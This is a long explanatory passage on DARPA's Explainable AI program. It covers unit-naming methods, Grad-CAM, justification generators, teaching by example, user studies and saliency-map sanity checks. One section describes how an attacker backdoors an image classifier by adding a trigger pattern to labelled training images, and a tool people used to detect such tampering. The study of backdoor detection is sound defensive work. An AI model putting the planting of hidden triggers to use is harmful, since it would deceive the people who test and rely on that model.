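3. Compare these areas with the labels for every concept, using the overlap score IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|. M is the area the unit picks out and L is the area people labelled, both totalled over the whole collection.
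4. Name the unit after its best-matching concept, and call it a detector if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit picks out 100,000 pixels, people labelled 300,000 pixels as "wheel", and 40,000 pixels belong to both. Together the two areas cover 360,000 pixels, so the score is 40,000 / 360,000, or 0.11, and the unit counts as a wheel detector. The cut-off is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

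They also asked people on Mechanical Turk whether the names fitted. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, raters could interpret 194 of the 256 units, and they accepted the method's name for 71% of those, compared with 91% for names written by other people. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, raters accepted only 37% of the method's names. The method can only name concepts in its collection, so a unit with a clear meaning may go unlabelled.

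Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are special or any mixture of them would do as well. They rotated the layer mathematically, so that each new value was a random blend of all 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network adjusted to undo it gives exactly the same answers. But the number of distinct concepts that single values matched fell by 80%. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate while one is much easier to interpret, a possibility that DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability left out. Bau and colleagues also compared four network designs and found more detectors in the deeper ones. This is contrary to the chart's trend, although a network with many named units is still far from one that a person can follow.

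Naming what a unit responds to doesn't show whether the network uses it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by switching units off. Their network had learned to name scenes without object labels, but the 512 units in its last convolutional layer included detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would score 50%.

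| Units switched off | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Switching off those 20 units only slightly reduced the network's accuracy across all scenes, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Results were similar for the other scene types. This is much stronger evidence than a heat map because it ties a nameable part of the network to a particular ability.

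The same kind of test could have exposed the truck classifier's flaw. If the units that mattered most for "truck" turned out to be road detectors, its developers would know that it relied on roads. There is a precedent in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, where Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) followed individual units through training and saw two that first detected roads, one of which became a car detector and the other an airplane detector.

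The original Network Dissection paper credits the National Science Foundation, a Pentagon fellowship and several companies, but not the XAI program. The longer version by Zhou and colleagues and the paper reporting the 2020 experiments both credit the program, which supported the MIT group as part of Raytheon BBN's team. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers still try to name units, and now also the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a network's mixed activations.

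Raytheon BBN wanted to turn the names into sentences for users. Gunning and Aha give the example of a system that calls an object a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. Such a sentence has a better basis than the one in the truck example, because units inside the network did respond to wheels and handlebars. But it is faithful only if those units affected the answer, and checking that requires a test like the one on ski resorts.

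### Grad-CAM: heat maps from inside the network

Raytheon BBN's system also highlighted the parts of a picture that influenced its answer, using Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech released the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016), seven months before the program's teams began work. The program therefore adopted Grad-CAM rather than originating it, although Georgia Tech was on BBN's team and Gunning and Aha list the method among the team's techniques.

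Grad-CAM starts from the activation grids in the last convolutional layer. For each unit k, it computes how much the score y for the chosen label would rise if the unit's activation rose slightly at each position. This rate is the gradient. It averages the gradients over all positions to get one weight for the unit, then adds up the grids using those weights and keeps only the positive totals:

αₖ = average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

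heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Suppose one unit responds to wheels and another to roads, and their weights for "truck" are 0.1 and 0.7. At a spot where the wheel unit reads 2 and the road unit reads 0, the heat is 0.2. Where the wheel unit reads 0 and the road unit reads 2, the heat is 1.4, so the map highlights the road more strongly. With the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map was a grid of 14 by 14 squares, which they stretched over the picture. The map is coarse, but it takes only one run through the network and part of a run backwards, while RISE needs thousands of runs.

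The method works for any output with a gradient, including answers to questions about pictures, which BBN used it to explain. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant in a photograph, the map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red base and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap. Selvaraju and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hair. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the pictures by gender, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82% to 90%.

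Averaging the gradients loses information, because a unit that raises the score in one part of the picture and lowers it in another may end up with a weight near zero. Selvaraju and colleagues checked faithfulness by comparing their maps with the effect of covering each part of the picture in turn. Grad-CAM scored 0.254, where 1 means the two methods rank the parts identically and 0 means there is no relationship. That was higher than the three earlier methods they tried, which scored between 0.168 and 0.220, but it is still weak support for reading a Grad-CAM map as a record of what the network used.

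### Networks trained to write justifications

Berkeley's team also built systems that explain their decisions in English. Gunning and Aha list these among the team's post-hoc explanations and cite a 2018 paper by Dong Huk Park and colleagues, whose system wrote a justification and pointed to evidence in the picture. The team's test problems included answering questions about pictures and recognising activities.

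To train such a system, developers first ask people to justify the correct answers. Someone might write that a man is skiing because he is on a snowy slope and holding poles. The developers then train a second network to write similar sentences when it receives the picture and the answer. The usual way to train a text generator is to minimise

−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, picture, answer)

where wₜ is the next word of the person's sentence. The total is small when the network gives a high probability to each word the person chose. So the training rewards a network for writing what a person would write. Nothing in the formula measures how the first network reached its answer. If developers replaced a classifier that detects wheels with one that detects roads, and both labelled the training pictures correctly, the people's sentences would stay the same and so would the target.

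Developers can reduce this problem by feeding some of the first network's internal values to the second. This makes a faithful explanation possible, but the formula still doesn't reward it. Petsiuk and colleagues, members of the same team, wrote that models trained on human justifications "do not produce high-fidelity explanations", and gave this as a reason for building RISE from the model's own responses.

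These sentences can still help a user catch a mistake in a particular case. If the system labels a bird a downy woodpecker and mentions a red spot on its crown, the user can look for the spot, and its absence would be a good reason to doubt the label.

### Readable models and teaching by example

Fewer teams worked on models that people can read directly. UCLA's team used and-or graphs, which describe a scene as parts within parts. An "and" node requires all of its parts, and an "or" node allows alternatives. For example, a truck might need wheels, a cab, and either a flatbed or a box. When the system interprets a video, it selects the branches that apply, and the user can ask about any of them. Gunning and Aha note that the graphs rest on features from neural networks. A user can therefore see how the system combined a cab and wheels into a truck, but not why it took a dark patch for a wheel.

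The University of Texas at Dallas used tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees. These models combine logical rules with probabilities, and "tractable" means a computer can answer questions about them in a reasonable time. The team applied them to videos of people cooking, and its interface let users read and correct the model.

Rutgers explained models by showing examples. Its method, Bayesian teaching, treats the user as a learner who revises her beliefs in the light of evidence, and looks for the examples that would lead such a learner to the model's own conclusion. If θ is that conclusion and D is a possible set of examples, the method chooses D with probability

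P(D | θ) = P_L(θ | D) · P(D) / Σ P_L(θ | D′) · P(D′)

P_L(θ | D) is the probability that a learner who sees D will conclude θ, and P(D) is the probability that the teacher would pick D without any particular aim. The denominator sums over all possible sets D′ so that the probabilities add up to one.

For example, suppose the analyst thinks the truck classifier is equally likely to rely on wheels or on roads, and the teacher can show her one photograph with the classifier's answer.

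| Photograph and answer | Learner's belief in "roads" afterwards | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Truck on a road: "truck" | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Empty field: "no truck" | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Truck in a meadow: "no truck" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Empty road: "truck" | 1 | 1/3 |

The first two photographs fit both theories, so they can't help the analyst choose between them. Either of the others would show which theory is right, so the method favours those. Seeing them would have prevented her mistake.

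The formula assumes that the learner is already considering the right idea. No example will teach "roads" to someone who is only choosing between wheels and headlights. It also assumes that the collection contains a telling example, but the classifier's training photographs had very few trucks in meadows. Developers also have to approximate the calculation, since there are about 41 billion ways to choose four pictures from a thousand. The examples are real inputs with the model's real outputs, so they can't misreport the model in the way that a sentence can, but the user may still draw the wrong lesson from them.

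### Saliency maps for Atari players

Oregon State's team studied whether saliency maps could explain an agent's series of decisions as well as a single label. Sam Greydanus and colleagues published a method for Atari games in 2018. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the method as altering part of a game frame and measuring how much the agent's policy changes. Repeating this across the frame gives a heat map, and repeating it frame by frame gives a video of what the agent responds to as it plays.

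Suppose an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong scores its options as 2.0 for moving up, 0.5 for moving down and 1.0 for staying put. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. One simple measure of the change is half the sum of the squared differences, which is (0.64 + 0.36 + 0) / 2, or 0.5. Blurring the scoreboard changes only the first score, to 1.9, and the measure is 0.005. The ball therefore shows up brightly and the scoreboard hardly at all. The calculation resembles RISE's, but it uses the scores for all of the agent's options instead of the score for one label.

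Cheng and colleagues point out that these maps tend to explain low-level features rather than high-level decisions. For the drone that turns left, a map of the camera image might highlight the hill, but it could not show a plan to save battery for the return leg, because the plan is not in the image.

Gunning and Aha summarise several ideas the autonomy teams had for explaining longer plans. Oregon State trained small networks to reduce an agent's decision to a few features, and asked experts to describe each feature in words. Carnegie Mellon traced an agent's choices to the training data that had influenced them most. PARC's interface for simulated drones drew the flight path on a map and divided it into segments, so the operator could ask about a stretch of the mission instead of a single turn.

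## What the program's user studies measured and found, 2017–2021

DARPA asked the program's psychology team to work out how to tell whether any of these methods helped the people who used them. Robert Hoffman led the team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists the other members as Clancey himself, Gary Klein of MacroCognition and Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University. The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's evaluator, used the team's model of explanation to test the developers' systems.

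### From explanation to reliance

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out what an explanation has to achieve. Initial instruction gives a user a rough mental model of the system, and good explanations help her correct it. With a better mental model, she makes better decisions and learns when to trust the system, so she relies on it appropriately.

The team presented this chain as a hypothesis, and any link in it can fail. The explanation that the truck classifier had found wheels satisfied the analyst who read it but made her mental model worse. The team therefore proposed separate measures for the different links.

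| What the evaluator wants to know | Instrument |
|---|---|
| Is the explanation well made? | A checklist for researchers who did not build the system |
| Does the user feel that she understands? | A satisfaction scale |
| Does she actually understand? | Tasks such as predicting the system's next output |
| Why did she want an explanation? | A checklist of six reasons |
| Does she trust the system, and would she follow its advice? | A trust scale, repeated during the experiment |
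| Do she and the system do the job better together? | Scores on the job itself |

The team tested the satisfaction scale on people before recommending it. They drafted nine statements for users to agree or disagree with, asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting which were essential, and set aside one that many found confusing. Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of familiar technologies such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30. With so few raters, this large gap just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, which is a p-value (the chance of seeing such a gap if there were no real difference) below 0.05. The team reported only that p was below 0.08.

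The test was easy because the team had made the bad explanations sparse and added irrelevant details and some mistakes. A false explanation that was fluent and detailed would have been much harder to mark down. The analyst with the truck classifier would have strongly agreed with one statement on the scale, "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system.

Measuring what users understand takes more work. Researchers can ask them to think aloud, draw a diagram of the system, look for planted mistakes in an explanation, or predict what the system will do. Hoffman and colleagues recommended using more than one of these tasks because their results can conflict. In earlier research, people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting what it would do, and people ran a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked.

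A researcher can score a user's account of how a system works by counting how many of the statements in it also appear in an expert's account. This method suits cruise control because engineers know how it works. For a neural network, researchers usually have no expert account to compare with, unless the experimenter built in the behaviour on purpose.

The team also worried that explanations might suppress curiosity. Users who get too much detail, or can't ask questions, may stop investigating and keep a flawed mental model. The checklist of reasons was meant to detect this by recording whether users wanted to know what the system had just done, what it would do next, or why it had surprised them.

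Trust is the hardest of these measurements to interpret. People usually have a mixture of justified and unjustified trust in a system, along with justified and unjustified mistrust, and the mixture changes as they see the system succeed and fail. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argued that explanations should raise trust only where it is justified.

Hoffman and colleagues suggested measuring performance by counting successes, or by counting how many trials a user needs to reach a set standard. They also suggested that the "most powerful and direct" test might be how readily people adopt a system. This is a strange recommendation, because they carefully distinguished satisfaction from understanding and noted that shallow explanations may be enough to persuade many users to adopt a system.

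They set no pass marks and left policymakers to decide how good an explanation has to be, because the standard depends on the task. A 90% success rate, for example, would be poor for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome but miraculous for one who operates on spines.

### The four test conditions

Gunning and Aha describe an evaluation plan in which people do the same task under four conditions. The scores in the table are invented to illustrate what each comparison measures.

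| Condition | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Explainable system with explanations hidden | 74 |
| Explainable system with partial explanations | 79 |
| Explainable system with full explanations | 80 |
| Conventional system that cannot explain itself | 82 |

Users made six more correct decisions with the explanations than without them (first and third rows). The second row shows that they get nearly all of this benefit from part of the explanation, so the developers could drop the rest. But users would do best with the conventional system, presumably because its model is more accurate. A team that ran only the first three conditions would report a success without learning that the conventional system was better.

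Mueller and colleagues also urged AI researchers to report their participants, instructions, tasks and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do. The teams' published studies vary a good deal in how closely they follow either recommendation.

### The program's own summary

In July 2021, Matt Turek, by then the program's manager, put the results of its user studies on a single slide. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, counted 12,700 participants. Of these, 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for instance on Mechanical Turk, while researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. He listed these lessons:

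- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for them to help.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting them can make users perform worse.
- Measurements can change over time.
- Users trust a system significantly more if they can give it advice as well as receive explanations.

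All of this is plausible, but the slide gives no effect sizes, so a reader can't tell how hard a task has to be before explanations help, or how much they help then. The only report it cites dates from May 2019 and covers the first phase, when each team chose its own test problem and measures. The participant total is also less impressive than it looks, because it combines many different experiments. Four of the published studies had 124 participants (Oregon State), 18 (Charles River Analytics), 15 (Carnegie Mellon) and 8 (Rutgers).

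The first lesson concerns only preference. The last concerns only trust and comes from Berkeley's work on self-driving cars, in which people gave the driving system advice as written rules. Turek reports that the advice also made the cars safer. If so, the extra trust may have been justified, but he gives no figures for the gain in trust or in safety.

The third lesson matters most for appropriate reliance. Users don't know in advance which answers are wrong. Suppose explanations lead the analyst to catch 6 more of the truck classifier's 20 wrong answers, but also to reject 6 more of its 80 right ones. She makes the same number of correct decisions as she would without the explanations, even though they helped her when the classifier was wrong.

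### More acceptance without better predictions

Charles River's study of its Amidar interface is an example of users liking explanations without learning much from them. Druce and colleagues split 18 people into two groups, one with the explanation interface and one with only the video of the game. Everyone watched three agents play and filled in questionnaires, then looked at 36 still frames and predicted how well each agent would do.

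| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 2.67 | 4.02 |
| Trust | 2.60 | 3.32 |

The increase in acceptance was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the increase in trust was not (p = 0.058). The paper's abstract describes both as significant. Predictions improved only slightly, and the team concluded that users had perhaps not learned a significantly better mental model. The participants who received explanations also had about 15 minutes of training, while the others had less than five. Every questionnaire item was a positive statement, so participants who tend to agree with statements would have raised the scores.

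The original Amidar agent had memorised its moves, so higher trust may not have been the right outcome. A user who fully understood that weakness might well have rated the agent lower, and the explanations would then have scored worse on the questionnaire.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a larger study by Oregon State's team, measured two kinds of understanding separately. The team recruited 124 people, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, and wrote a simple strategy game in which an agent has to attack one of four parts of the map each turn. Participants went through 14 of the agent's decisions. For each one, they saw the map, predicted the target, and then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received.

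One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got reward bars, and one got both. The team trained the agent to predict its future points separately for six types of event, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and it attacks the target with the highest total. Reward bars show all six predictions for each target, so a viewer can see which predicted gains and losses led to the agent's choice.

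At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas. People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). People who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored significantly higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086).

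The reward bars also exposed a flaw in the agent's neural network. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes made random moves that did hit friendly units, and its predictions still reflected those accidents. Only eight participants, none with AI training, noticed the flaw, but all eight had seen the reward bars.

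No group got better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 decisions. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain. At three others, the group with no explanations did best and the group with both kinds of explanation did worst. One person with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with all the maps and bars tried to take everything into account. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice between similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing.

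Anderson and colleagues also found that the group with both explanations needed more extra time than the saliency and reward groups combined. Its members ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. These results fit Turek's points about easy tasks and the effort of reading explanations.

So people could learn to describe the agent's general aims and still fail to predict its next move. The psychology team had warned that different measures of a mental model might disagree in this way. An operator deciding whether to give an agent a task probably needs to predict what it will do more than to describe its aims.

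### Radiologists and a network that reads x-rays

The Oregon State participants made each prediction before seeing its explanation, so only earlier explanations could help them. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, showed seven radiology residents and a medical student the explanation before they made each prediction. The study tested Rutgers' method of teaching by example on a network that detects pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall, in x-rays. Turek describes the work as a collaboration with GE Healthcare and notes that pneumothorax is common on the battlefield.

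In each of eight trials, a participant diagnosed an x-ray and then looked at four training examples: one correct and one incorrect diagnosis of pneumothorax, and one correct and one incorrect all-clear. The participant then saw a saliency map of the original x-ray and predicted the network's answer. Participants averaged six correct predictions out of eight. Someone who diagnosed every x-ray correctly and assumed that the network was also correct would have scored four, because the researchers had chosen x-rays so that the network was wrong in half of the trials.

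This is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears, because the maps revealed much of the answer that participants were supposed to predict. The network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to an affected area, and diagnoses pneumothorax if enough pixels have a high probability. The saliency map faithfully shows those probabilities, so a participant who saw a large bright patch could guess the network's answer without knowing anything about when it tends to fail.

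In 16 more trials, the researchers revealed the network's answer and asked whether the participant would certify the network for similar x-rays.

| Decision | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 46 | 25 |
| Did not certify | 18 | 39 |

Participants certified the network in 72% of the cases it got right and 39% of those it got wrong, which Folke and colleagues take as a sign of appropriate trust. But the participants were radiologists, who can read x-rays themselves, and they mostly certified the network when they agreed with it. Of the 25 mistaken certifications, they justified 16 by saying the network had the right answer. They could have made these judgments without any explanation, and the study had no condition without explanations to test this. Half of these trials included the teaching examples as well as a saliency map and half included only the map, and the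 examples made no reliable difference.

A few individual decisions are more persuasive. Five times, participants agreed with the network's answer but refused to certify it. Some thought the network had focused on the wrong area, and others had noticed that it did badly on certain kinds of case, such as lungs that had already been operated on. DARPA hoped to see this kind of judgement, but five decisions are too few to show how often explanations produce it.

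### StarCraft II agents with planted faults

For its final study, Charles River deliberately gave its agents faults, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct mental model would contain. They needed a game people could understand quickly. In a first attempt, Druce and colleagues found that no one without a background in AI could learn the many behaviours of a capable StarCraft II agent in the hour or so available.

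In the study's custom game, two groups of five marines defend a base against waves of three enemies. The player can control both groups or hand one over to the agent. After each wave, the player gets 20 points for every surviving marine and up to 100 more depending on the condition of a supply depot. The agents failed in about a third of the waves, when they stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy. One agent did this whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

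The participants had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. They played alone, then with an agent, and then with the agent again after CAMEL had explained its behaviour. They chose when to use the agent. This is a good test of appropriate reliance because players lose points if they trust the agent at the wrong moment or don't use it when it would have helped.

Explanations improved participants' mental models and scores, and the team found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Players got better at choosing when to use the agent. Some also positioned their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the agent would keep working. This tactic suggests that they understood the fault in the agent.

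This is the program's best published evidence that explanations can produce appropriate reliance, though the conditions were favourable. Each fault followed a fixed rule about the positions, health and numbers of units, and CAMEL's explanations use the same terms. An experimenter led each participant through a tutorial and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. Practice may also account for some of the improvement, since the round with explanations always came last. Druce and colleagues leave the full results to another publication, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

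Even with this much help, some players kept mental models that the team calls "impressively wrong". Several saw a few failures, decided the agent was terrible, and didn't want to use it again. Others treated it as a person who was "scared of the big enemies". Most troubling, some players understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail like that.

In the truck example, the faithful explanation "there is a road underneath" was supposed to warn the analyst because it was strange. These players instead concluded that the strange explanation must be wrong. Faithful explanations of neural networks will often be strange, which is a serious problem if accuracy alone is supposed to make them useful. Druce and colleagues found that showing players sharply contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour helped. They also suggested that a simpler and less capable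 agent may be a better partner if people can predict it.

### Explanations that come after the decision

Charles River explained its agents in a review after the game, much as DARPA had proposed for its test operator. PARC's team had less success with explanations that came after a decision. Its participants had to judge which of two imperfect simulated drones was better for delivering supplies in mountainous country. The system's explanations described the advantages of a drone's plan and the reasons for them, and marked on a map any risks the participant might have overlooked.

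Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli report in *Explaining autonomous drones* (2021) that these explanations had only a small effect on people's ability to work out for themselves which drone was better. On reflection, the researchers thought it would be more useful to explain the plans before people decide.

An explanation given before a decision can help just by pointing out a hill the user missed, but one given afterwards helps only if the user learns something that still applies on the next mission. That was possible in the StarCraft II study, where a single rule covered all of an agent's planted failures. A drone's success depends on many combinations of terrain, flight decisions and mission goals, so an explanation of one flight probably doesn't help users much in predicting the next. If so, DARPA's idea of reviewing a mission and then deciding what to delegate will work best for systems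 that fail in simple, consistent ways.

### Finding classifiers that someone has tampered with

Carnegie Mellon's team also worked with planted faults, but asked people to find them. An attacker can tamper with a classifier by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and giving those images a label of the attacker's choice. The trained classifier returns that label when a picture contains the trigger but otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing will not reveal the problem.

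*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) describes a tool for detecting classifiers that have been tampered with. The tool alters pictures until the classifier changes its answer, in a way that tends to bring out the colours of a backdoor trigger. The user picks a suspicious patch, pastes it onto other pictures, and checks whether it changes the classifier's answer. Fifteen people with a basic knowledge of machine learning used one of three tools to decide which classifiers had been tampered with. The five with the full tool were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for a simpler version and 52% for saliency maps.

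The saliency maps had little chance of revealing the trigger, because the researchers computed them on clean pictures, which don't contain it. The simpler version is a fairer comparison, though with five people in each group, one or two talented people could account for much of the gap. More convincingly, the patches that people made with the full tool fooled tampered classifiers on 97% of pictures and clean classifiers on only 6%, so the users had found real weaknesses and hadn't just guessed well.

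The tool works because users can test their suspicions on the classifier itself rather than take an explanation on trust. For example, someone could test the truck classifier by painting out the road. This suits a developer or inspector with time to investigate better than an analyst with two hundred photographs to get through. Sun and colleagues note that the method does not directly apply to other kinds of trigger, such as a filter over the whole picture.

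### Better accuracy without any users

Turek's slides also include a result that involved no users. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) used saliency maps to correct a classifier's mistakes automatically. The system takes the classifier's three or five most likely answers and finds the parts of the picture that best support each one. A second network, trained on similar patches from training pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, scores how well each patch fits its proposed answer. The system then combines these scores with the classifier's original ones and chooses again.

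| Test pictures | Original accuracy | With Guided Zoom (three answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

For birds, the gain amounts to about 160 more correct answers on a test set of roughly 6,000 pictures, and considering five possible answers raised accuracy to 85.4%. Bargal and colleagues also improved a stronger classifier, from 86.5% to 87.6%. This counts against the idea that work on explanation must reduce accuracy. But the method works without anyone looking at the maps, so the result doesn't show whether they help people understand the classifier.

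Bargal and colleagues describe the method as making sure that a classifier has "the right reasons" for its answer, which they define as reasons that match those behind its correct answers in training. The truck classifier would pass that check, because it relied on patches of road when it correctly labelled trucks in training.

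## Tests of whether explanations are true to the model, 2018–2026

User studies rarely settle whether an explanation is true, because people can believe a false explanation and still predict a model's answers well on a set of test photographs. From 2018, researchers checked explanations against the models themselves. Several popular methods did badly on these tests, and some of the tests turned out to be flawed.

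### Randomising a network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether a saliency map changes when what the network has learned is destroyed. A map that reflects that learning should change. An edge detector, a standard tool that outlines the objects in a picture, would fail this test because it uses no network. Its outlines still look very similar to some saliency maps, so judging maps by eye is unreliable.

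The test has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and carry on until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages on a large network trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

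| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the score changes as each pixel changes | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | A coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, dropping negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The Grad-CAM map multiplied by the Guided Backprop map | Failed |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | Mixed |
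| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a blank picture to the real one | Mixed |

The Guided Backprop maps stayed the same even when every weight in the network was random. The mixed results arose because randomisation changed the signs of the scores more than their sizes. With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out a photographed bird in the map after several stages of randomisation, and the sizes of the scores stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random.

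The bird remains visible in the map because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is. The shape of the digit therefore appears in the map even if the network has learned nothing about digits.

This was fairly good news for the XAI program, since Raytheon BBN's team used plain Grad-CAM, which passed. The test did not include LIME or RISE, which compute their explanations from the model's outputs and so can't be independent of the model in the same way. Passing is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the network and still misdescribe it.

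### Objections to the test

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the developers of Integrated Gradients, were the first to object. They replied to an early version of *Sanity Checks* in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Their method passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores, and *Sanity Checks* reports results with and without them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise reports that the correlation for Integrated Gradients fell close to zero after randomising the last layer alone. The method therefore does respond to the network, but a heat map that shows only the size of each score hides much of the response.

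Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the similarity between maps of trained and untrained networks to the choice of pictures. If a picture contains only a single digit, maps of both networks may reasonably highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld therefore made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name one and ignore the other. Guided Backprop then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. Their evidence is mostly example maps, although the dispute began with a warning about judging maps by eye. But they knew what a correct map should look like, because they had designed the task.

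Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test also gives high scores to noise. A method that returned random dots would get an excellent score, because its maps before and after randomisation would be completely different. Gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which may partly explain why they do so well on the test.

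Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network working. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, so that it survives when the layer is randomised. Binder and colleagues found that randomising certain layers in such a network left its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories strongly correlated with the old ones. Because the network had barely changed, a faithful map of it should look much the same.

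They also ran a different test, which covered parts of a picture with a blurred copy to check whether the highest-scoring parts mattered most to the network. On this test, Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders.

The randomisation test is therefore a poor way to rank methods, but the objections to it only partly defend Guided Backprop. The objection that lower layers stay intact does not apply when every layer is random, and Guided Backprop's maps did not change even then. The maps evidently reflect something about the network when a picture contains several objects. On an ordinary photograph of one bird, a user cannot tell how much of the map comes from the network and how much from the bird.

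### Moving the bricks and the enemies

People draw bolder conclusions from saliency maps for game-playing agents because they use them to explain strategy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. Some could not be tested, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

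David Jensen was also a member of Charles River's XAI team. He and his colleagues used that team's approach of experimenting on the agent to check three kinds of saliency map, including the kind produced by the Oregon State team's blurring method. Their paper credits an Air Force contract and does not name DARPA.

Atrey and colleagues first restated each claim so that a test could prove it wrong. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and according to a well-known story, agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim for it. Saliency maps light up around the tunnel, which seems to support the story. If the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel further to the left should light up as well. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the whole wall of bricks sideways. The tunnel became less prominent on the maps when it moved left and more prominent when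 it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to match did not restore the original pattern, so the highlighting depended on the tunnel's position.

The other two cases come from Amidar, the game in which Charles River's first agent had memorised its moves. The agent tested here had learned with a different algorithm. The maps constantly highlighted the displayed score, so Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. Every change reduced the agent's earnings, by differing amounts, but the highlighting on the score hardly changed. Changes in the maps correlated only weakly with changes in the agent's earnings (0.04 to 0.27).

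The maps correctly showed that the agent responded to the score, which a human player would ignore. This was useful, but the maps did not show what the agent used the score for or which changes would hurt its performance most.

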